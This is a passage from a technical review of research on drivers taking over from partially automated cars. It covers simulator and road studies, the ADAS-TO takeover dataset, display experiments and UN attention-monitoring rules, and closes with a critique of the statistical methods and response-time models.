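Few experiments have measured the same takeover in a simulator and on the road. Eriksson and colleagues tried to, using takeover requests. Twenty-six drivers used a simulator without motion, and 12 others drove a Tesla with Autopilot on the M40 and M42 motorways. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice and a display asked them to hand over control or take it back. The requests were not urgent, and the researchers told drivers to respond only when they felt it was safe.

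The median time to resume control was 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the road, and the slowest times were 25.75 and 15.41 seconds. Eriksson and colleagues think that the greater risk on the road explains most of the difference. But simulator drivers had to press a button on a touchscreen, whereas Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk. The Tesla drivers had also used driver assistance before and completed extra driver training that the insurance required.

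This gap of about 1.5 seconds is difficult to apply to silent failures. It cannot simply be subtracted, because the steering model's latency for the average driver on the motorway bend is only 1.4 seconds. If road drivers were instead a third faster, that driver would respond after 0.9 seconds and have 1.8 seconds left. But drivers must also notice a silent failure, and an experiment with an explicit request cannot show how much faster they do so on the road.

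Eriksson and colleagues conclude that simulators have relative validity, meaning that effects found in them go in the same direction on the road even if the times differ. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.97 between response times in the simulator and on the road. They matched drivers in pairs, pooled the response times for each setting and sorted both lists from fastest to slowest before correlating them. Any two sorted lists rise together, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed. The result does suggest that both distributions have a similar shape, with a few very slow responses. But the experiment did not vary factors such as a memory task or the severity of the failure, so it does not show that these would affect drivers by a similar amount in both settings.

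Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) staged failures in a real car for *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*. They modified an Infiniti so that its lane centring could run at high or low capability, and seated a safety driver in the back with a second steering wheel. Ninety-six people drove it first on public roads and then on a test track, where they texted, watched videos or only supervised. Halfway through the track session, either the car left its lane or the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a slow vehicle.

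The researchers described the system to some drivers as more capable than it was, and to others as less capable. Neither the description nor the system's real capability affected response times. But each of the four groups was split between two events, leaving only about a dozen drivers per combination, so the experiment could have detected only large differences. Some drivers left braking for the slow vehicle to the adaptive cruise control.

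The drivers' behaviour before and after the event was more informative. On public roads, drivers who had heard the more favourable description were more likely to take their hands off the wheel. After the surprise event, all groups kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more of the time. A single failure changed how people supervised a real car, which supports the view that practised drivers in a simulator are better prepared than drivers facing their first failure.

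### Takeovers recorded on real roads

Wang and Zhou took their recordings from ADAS-TO, their own collection of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary roads. The recordings cover 99 car models and come from openpilot, open-source driver assistance software that can either steer and brake the car or only record while the factory system does so. About two thirds of the clips show factory systems. Each clip lasts 20 seconds, with the moment the automation disengages in the middle, and combines video of the road with the car's speed, pedal, steering and radar data.

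Drivers made most of these takeovers, almost 10,000, to turn, change lanes, or stop for a red light or stop sign. The researchers removed these and watched the remaining clips, which left 6,206 takeovers during continued lane keeping or car following. When they relabelled 325 clips without seeing the first label, the two labels agreed 79% of the time, so the sorting is not exact.

In 65.6% of the reviewed takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act while the automation was still engaged. The median lead was 0.08 seconds. This is expected of systems that switch off when the driver brakes, but it means researchers should time the driver's response by the first pedal or steering input, not by the disengagement.

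Safety margins often continued to shrink after the takeover. Of the 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement, 78.5% had a lower minimum time to collision in the 5 seconds after disengagement than in the 5 seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

Those drivers did not necessarily respond badly. Time to collision starts to rise only when the driver brakes harder than the vehicle ahead by more than c²/s, where c is the closing speed and s the gap. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind a vehicle that is travelling 10 m/s slower at a steady speed. Braking at 1.25 m/s² is just enough to avoid a collision, but the time to collision rises at once only if the driver brakes at more than 2.5 m/s². A driver who immediately brakes at 2 m/s² will avoid the collision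 with 15 metres to spare, but the time to collision will first fall from 4 seconds to a minimum of 3.9 seconds after 1.1 seconds. In such cases the margin at takeover overstates the smallest margin the driver will have, which is why the steering predictions needed a point of no return above zero.

Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 takeovers with signs of danger. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those cases, the vehicle ahead was clearly visible in the video, but the car's recorded data omitted it, included it late or did not match the video. These 97 cases are the most likely silent failures in the collection. The recordings do not show whether a sensor, the software or the logging was at fault.

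The dataset offers little direct evidence on lane departures. Of 3,820 takeovers with usable lane data, 151 (4%) had a time to lane crossing below 1 second at some point in the 5 seconds after disengagement. This measures how drivers steered once in control. Testing the steering model requires the margin at the driver's first action and the time budget, but the dataset gives no starting point for the budget.

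### Excess looming as a predictor of takeover

As the section on braking described, drivers in Wang and Zhou's data were more likely to take over when the car closed in faster than a human driver would have let it. The calculation rests on a standard car-following formula:

braking = 3.21 × v^0.74 × s^−0.22 × looming

The car's speed is v and the gap is s. The driver responds after a delay of 0.34 seconds. In the earlier braking example, 3 seconds after the van begins to slow, the car is travelling at 27.8 m/s with a gap of 54 metres and looming of about 0.19 per second. For these values, the formula gives braking of about 3 m/s². The researchers tested the formula on drivers whose data had not been used to fit it, and supplied the movements of the vehicle ahead. Its predictions of the gap over 5 seconds had a typical error of 1.3 metres.

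Excess looming is the amount by which the actual looming exceeded what the formula gives for a human in control over the past second, or zero if it did not. The researchers compared closing episodes that ended in a disengagement with episodes from the same drives in which the automation stayed on. They divided each episode into quarter-seconds and used a logistic regression to predict whether the automation would disengage in the next one:

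log odds = baseline + f₁(closing speed) + f₂(looming) + b₃ × (rate of change of looming) + b₄ × (excess looming) + controls

The baseline depends on the time since closing began, and f₁ and f₂ are smooth curves. The controls are speed, type of recording and radar tracking quality. The model estimates the hazard rate used in survival analysis, in discrete time steps. The estimate of b₄ is 18.5, so an extra 0.01 per second of excess looming multiplies the odds by e^0.185, the 20% rise mentioned earlier (95% interval 11% to 31%).

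The effect is modest over the range that drivers commonly experienced. Moving from the median excess (0.0036 per second) to the 90th percentile (0.0146) raises the odds by about 23%. The estimated odds ratio per 0.01 fell to 1.13 when the researchers used only takeovers with a comparison episode from the same drive, and rose to 1.24 when they left out the five drivers with the most clips.

A more flexible machine-learning model predicted disengagements about equally well from the last second of motion, without using excess looming. Other car-following formulas gave similar improvements. Excess looming is therefore best seen as an easy-to-interpret summary of how the car has been closing in. An accumulator that sums ordinary looming might explain much of the same pattern.

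### Takeovers without a failure

ADAS-TO cannot show how long drivers take to respond to silent failures, because drivers may take over without a request when nothing has failed. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) describes an earlier study that classified 739 takeovers by eight Tesla and eight Cadillac drivers as normal, braking, accelerating or evasive. A driver who accelerates may want to go faster, and even one who brakes may just prefer a larger gap than the automation keeps.

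To measure latency from such recordings, an analyst must decide when the driver had reason to act. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* proposes starting the clock at the first surprising evidence, which requires a model of what the driver expected. Excess looming could be used to identify that evidence, but it was above zero in 79% of the quarter-seconds in Wang and Zhou's main analysis, so the analyst would have to decide how much excess counts as surprising. A higher threshold would start the clock later and make every driver seem quicker.

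*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* mainly models surprising behaviour by other road users. In a silent failure, the driver's own car does something unexpected, so surprise should be measured against what that driver thought the automation would do. Recordings of the road and the controls do not contain this expectation.

Every clip in ADAS-TO also contains a takeover, so the collection leaves out drivers who never acted. Like the steering model, a model fitted to it would omit the drivers who matter most for crashes. The comparison episodes, in which the automation stayed on, do not supply these missing cases, because the researchers chose stretches without a disengagement within 60 seconds. To estimate how often drivers miss a failure, researchers would need continuous recordings in which they could identify every failure, whether or not anyone responded.

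## What the models imply for supporting drivers

In the braking model, drivers may respond late after a failure because they discount the looming that a working system would produce. A display that marks every object the car has detected could speed up their response. If a van ahead has no mark, drivers have no reason to expect the car to brake for it, so all of its looming counts as evidence that they need to brake.

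For the van braking at 3.5 m/s², this would cut the average latency from 3.9 seconds to 2.7, the same as with ordinary cruise control. But if drivers respond late because they are less alert, the display would not shorten the latency unless it also made them more alert. Testing such a display would also help show which of the two explanations of late braking is right.

Showing drivers the car's planned path could expose a mismatch sooner. If the car begins to follow the wrong lane marking, a line drawn several seconds ahead bends towards the road edge while the car is still in the middle of the lane. The line reveals only faults in the plan, though. In the steering experiment of Mole and colleagues, the error was in how the car turned, so the displayed path could have looked correct throughout.

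Attention monitoring addresses the problem that drivers miss evidence of a failure while looking away. Practice with failures changes what drivers expect. It could matter most, because surprise delays a response by about a second, and a one-second delay raised the predicted lane departures on both example bends to more than 75%. An alert 6 seconds before the failure also helped in the Toronto experiments, but a car can give one only if it foresees the failure.

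| Support | What it could change | Evidence from silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Marking detected objects | How much looming the driver discounts | Raised awareness in a simulator, with an uncertain effect on takeovers |
| Showing the planned path | How early a mismatch is visible | Mixed results |
| Attention monitoring | Evidence missed during glances | On a test track, reminders restored gaze, but some drivers still crashed |
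| Practice with failures | What the driver expects | Drivers responded faster to later failures in two simulator experiments |

The evidence that practice speeds up drivers' responses is indirect, because those experiments repeated failures for reasons other than testing practice. Each lasted a few hours at most, so they cannot show whether a driver who practised once would still respond faster a year later.

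### A test of two displays

Wang and colleagues tested the first two kinds of support in a moving-base simulator that played back recorded drives through a town. The 48 drivers, half of them women, were 23 to 42 years old, had driven at least 5,000 km in the past year and were familiar with driver assistance. Graphics drawn over the view of the road imitated a head-up display, which projects information onto the windshield.

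There were four groups of twelve drivers. The first had no display. The second saw coloured boxes and labels on the objects the car had detected. The third saw a green line showing the car's path over the next 3 to 5 seconds and a shaded area showing its stopping distance. The fourth saw both displays. Half of each group drove by day and half by night.

Each driver practised one silent failure and then met six more. Three hazards were in plain view: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, and roadworks. The other three were hidden at first, behind trees and fences at a junction, an advertising board or a parked vehicle. When the car missed a hazard, the box around it was missing, the green line ran through it, or both.

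The simulator paused as soon as the driver braked or steered. The researchers measured lead time, the safety margin at takeover. After each event, drivers rated their awareness of the situation, their trust and how safe they had felt. These are the estimated effects on lead time and on the odds that the driver took over at all.

| Comparison | Lead time (95% interval) | Odds of taking over |
|---|---|---|
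| Night instead of day | −0.59 s (−0.89 to −0.29) | Divided by about 15 |
| Visible instead of hidden hazard | +1.06 s (0.83 to 1.29) | Multiplied by about 9 |
| One more point of self-rated awareness | +0.16 s (0.02 to 0.30) | Multiplied by about 5 |

The type of display does not appear in the final model of lead time, and it had no significant effect on whether drivers took over (p = 0.2). These results are only weak evidence against the displays. The researchers calculated that the experiment had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display. The regression also included awareness, so it could not detect any benefit that came through awareness.

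Wang and colleagues looked for that benefit with a path analysis, which splits a display's effect into a part that goes through awareness and a part that does not. In this analysis, a driver takes over when a hidden score passes a threshold, and effects are measured in units of roughly one standard deviation of that score.

| Display, compared with none | Through awareness | Remainder | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
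| Boxes on detected objects | +0.43 | +0.01 | +0.44 |
| Planned path | +0.33 | −0.34 | −0.02 |
| Both | +0.21 | −0.02 | +0.19 |

All three effects through awareness are statistically significant, and none of the remainders is. If drivers without a display took over in 80% of failures, an effect of 0.44 would raise that to about 90%. Showing the planned path had no overall benefit because the remainder cancelled the benefit through awareness, but the remainder is very uncertain, with an interval from −1.00 to 0.31. For lead time, only the boxes had a significant effect through awareness. They added about 0.17 seconds, less than a third of the lead time lost in darkness.

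This analysis is limited because drivers rated their awareness after they had caught or missed the hazard. Someone who has just failed to react to a pedestrian is likely to give a low rating, so the ratings could partly be a result of the takeover. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome may have influenced the ratings. The boxes might still have helped, but the experiment could not show that they did so by raising awareness.

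Drivers rated their awareness 0.25 points lower at night, on a scale up to 7, and trusted the car less. The paper's discussion describes awareness as higher at night, which contradicts its tables. Sensors on the forearm and calf showed that drivers were more likely to tense their muscles in the dark, so they may have been more on guard, but they still took over later and less often.

Wang and colleagues also recorded brain activity. Drivers with higher awareness ratings had weaker alpha waves over the parietal region, which is a known sign of visual attention. The researchers suggest that cars might one day use such signals to adapt their displays, but their regression explained only about 5% of the variation in alpha strength. Models in which the displays changed brain activity by changing drivers' awareness did not fit the data.

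### How the missed takeovers were counted

Wang and colleagues count 218 events and report that the driver did not take over in 32 of them (14.5% by their figure). But 48 drivers with six failures each make 288 events, so 70 are unaccounted for. The regression for lead time has 235 error degrees of freedom, which must be fewer than the events it used, so it must have used more than the 218 counted.

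The shortest lead time in the data is zero, which suggests that the researchers entered missed takeovers as zeros. If so, part of the 0.59 seconds lost at night may be missed takeovers counted a second time. Darkness cut the odds of a takeover so much that it probably accounts for most of the misses. If drivers missed a quarter of the night events and almost none of the day events, those who did take over at night would have had an average lead time of about 1.3 seconds. The zeros alone would then lower the night average by roughly 0.3 seconds, half of the reported effect. The 1.06 seconds for visible hazards would be inflated in the same way.

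Zero is also the wrong value for a driver who never acted, because that driver's response is censored. A survival model with a separate probability of never responding would handle these drivers better.

The outcome "took over" is also generous, because it includes any sufficient press of the brake or turn of the wheel before impact. At 50 km/h, a driver braking at 8 m/s² must start at least 0.87 seconds before the projected impact to stop in time. The average lead time was 1.1 seconds, with a standard deviation of almost 1 second, so many of the drivers counted as successes may have acted too late to stop. Because the simulator paused when they acted, we can't tell how many would have avoided the hazard by steering.

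### Trust in the planned path

The displays with the planned path raised trust more clearly than awareness. Trust ratings averaged about 46 and ranged from 0 to 91. Compared with drivers who had no display, those who saw the planned path rated their trust 15.5 points higher, and those who saw both the path and the boxes rated it 20.8 points higher. In direct comparisons with no display, only the boxes alone raised awareness significantly, by 0.61 points. Drivers who saw both were less aware than those who saw only the boxes, which Wang and colleagues attribute to clutter.

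More trust does not necessarily make drivers safer. On the Swedish test track, every driver who crashed while supervising the automation reported high trust, although these ratings also came after the event. Drivers who trust a display may check the line instead of the road, and a line that is almost always right gives them little reason to change that habit. Similarly, drivers have to spot a missed hazard without a box, and the boxes around other objects may draw their eyes away from it.

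The higher trust could also be justified. If the line showing the planned path runs through a pedestrian, the driver can see that the car has no plan to stop, and may reasonably trust a car whose mistakes are visible. Complacent drivers would look at the road less while the line was correct, or take over more slowly when it was wrong. Wang and colleagues did not report where drivers looked. The near-zero total effect of the planned path on takeovers is compatible with complacency but, with twelve drivers per group, also with a useful benefit.

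Other tests of showing drivers the planned path have had better results. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jung, Labriola and Baek, in which projecting a Level 2 car's planned trajectory on the windshield improved drivers' responses to silent failures. They also cite a 2021 study by Feierle and others as evidence that head-up displays can help when partial automation malfunctions. Wang and colleagues consider the scenarios in these studies relatively simple, so the benefit may be smaller in busy traffic, where drivers have more to look at.

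Drivers who wait for the car to act may see a box on a stopped car and assume that the automation will avoid it. A planned path drawn straight through the stopped car shows them that it won't, provided that the path matches what the automation will really do.

### What the rules require of attention monitoring

In countries that apply United Nations vehicle rules, UN Regulation No. 171 governs the approval of systems that both steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. Its original text has been in force since September 2024 (Official Journal of the European Union, *UN Regulation No 171*, 2024). The car must monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and where the driver is looking, and looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. Above 10 km/h, if the driver keeps looking away, the car must respond within the following times. The distances are for a car at 130 km/h.

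| Time since the driver looked away | Latest point for | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | A request to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 s | A stronger request with sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 s | An alert telling the driver to take over the steering at once | 469 m |
| 18 s | A response to an unavailable driver, which brings the car to a stop | 650 m |

A request for hands on the wheel must come within 5 seconds, or within 10 if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road. The version published a year later (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) keeps the same times for looking away and allows cars to omit the hands-on request on motorways at up to 130 km/h.

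In June 2026 a UN committee adopted another set of amendments (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). According to *Proposal for a 02 series of amendments* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), they cover manoeuvres that the car starts by itself, including away from motorways and while the driver's hands are off the wheel, as well as stricter monitoring of drivers. The previous amendments became binding only after a six-month notice period (United Nations, 2025), so the new ones will probably not apply before early 2027.

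GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. Norway's representative welcomed the stricter monitoring but worried that the new permissions would bring assistance too close to automated driving.

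The UN has also adopted a regulation on warnings for drivers who look away for too long, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) reports. Safety ratings from Euro NCAP in Europe and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States add some commercial pressure. Both organisations assess how well assisted cars monitor their drivers, but neither can keep a car off the market.

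The European Transport Safety Council objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. According to the regulation's own introduction, monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver is mentally disengaged. Almost all of the drivers who crashed on the Swedish track were watching the road, which supports the objection. Monitoring gaze can restore the evidence a driver would otherwise miss, but it does not help a driver who sees the hazard and expects the car to deal with it.

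### Warning times compared with response times

Many silent failures last less than the 5 seconds that a system can wait before its first request to a driver who has looked away. On the motorway bend described earlier, a car that stops turning reaches the lane line after 2.7 seconds. The steering model's average driver responds after 1.4 seconds, but that driver is watching the road. If a driver looked away just as the failure began, the car would leave the lane more than 2 seconds before the request has to come.

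The request can help if the driver looked away well before the failure. Suppose the driver acts one second after the request and then needs half a second to stay in the lane. The request must come no later than 1.2 seconds into the failure, so the driver must have been looking away for at least 3.8 seconds when the failure starts. On the rural bend, where the time budget is 1.6 seconds, the driver must have been looking away for at least 4.9 seconds.

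Braking failures leave more time, but 5 seconds can still be too long. In the earlier example, the van brakes at 3.5 m/s². If a driver with a gain of 4.8 looks away just as it starts to brake and looks back only when the request comes, the braking model predicts a response after 5.3 seconds, one second before impact. Avoiding the crash would then take braking of nearly 12 m/s², more than most cars' tyres can provide. If the car can brake at no more than 7.5 m/s², the driver has to look back within about 4.1 seconds to avoid the crash.

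Shorter glances never trigger the request by themselves. A driver could look away for 4 seconds, back at the road for a moment, and away again. The rules require carmakers to deal with repeated short glances but mostly let them choose how. The 2025 version also requires the car to repeat the request immediately if the driver looks back after a request and then, within the next 2 seconds, looks away again for at least a second.

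Monitoring may still help. A driver who knows that the car will warn about long glances away from the road may take fewer of them, which lowers the chance that a failure begins while the driver is looking away. The rules could therefore prevent many late responses, even though the warnings come too late in the failures that leave the least time to respond. Whether the rules do so depends on how drivers change their habits, which a model of response time cannot predict.

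Drivers can now drive hands-off, but the steering model predicts many more lane departures on the motorway bend when they first have to move their hands to the wheel. Keeping hands on the wheel may matter less for hazards that the driver must decide to avoid, since it made no detectable difference to crashes on the Swedish track.

### Adapting to the driver or to the moment

Adapting support, rather than giving it to every driver all the time, makes sense because warnings annoy people, displays clutter the view and both may encourage drivers to rely on them. Designers then need to decide whether a car should reserve its strongest support for certain drivers or for certain moments.

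In the steering model, most predicted lane departures came from slow drivers, which is a strong argument for helping them most. For a driver two standard deviations below the average severity slope who faces a failure with a 2-second budget, support that added 0.2 seconds to the driver's margin would cut the chance of a lane departure from 18% to about 2%. The same support would hardly matter to the average driver, who almost never leaves the lane. By Mole and colleagues' measure, most of the spread in their predictions comes from variation within drivers, which seems to favour adapting support to the moment, but that measure describes the spread of responses rather than the risk.

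Drivers who respond slowly are hard to identify because most drivers will meet too few failures to reveal how fast they respond. Characteristics such as age and driving skill hardly predicted how quickly drivers took over even when the car asked them to. A car could instead use more frequent behaviour, such as how long a driver's glances last or how quickly they respond to attention warnings. That would work only if this behaviour also predicts slow responses to silent failures, which remains to be tested.

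Adapting support to the moment has a different problem, because some of the variation within drivers may be unpredictable. In the steering experiment, each driver's responses still varied after the model had allowed for the severity of the failure and the memory task, which did not require drivers to look away. In an accumulation model, some of this variation would be random noise that no sensor could predict.

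A car that adapted its support to mental load would be responding to an effect less than half as large as this scatter.

This objection is much weaker for causes that are large and easy to observe. In the braking example, a badly timed 2-second glance delayed the response by more than a second. Real driving contains many such glances, and the car already measures gaze. The car could also prompt the driver to look at the road sooner on a bend or when closing on another vehicle, where 5 seconds is too long. Darkness is just as easy to detect. Wang and colleagues recommend displays that adapt to conditions such as night driving, but their groups were too small to test whether any display helped more at night than by day.

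Unpredictable variation can't be used to decide when to help drivers, but it does affect how much help they need, because support has to leave room for a slow response at any moment. Slowing from 70 to 60 mph before the motorway bend lengthens the time budget from 2.7 to 3.2 seconds. In the steering model, however, drivers use up almost two thirds of the extra time by responding later, and their responses become more scattered. For the slow driver above, the model predicts that departures fall only from about 11% to 9% at the lower speed, but to about 2% if detection is 0.2 seconds faster at the original speed. This comparison assumes that the spread keeps growing with the time budget, and it ignores that a slower car is easier to bring back into its lane.
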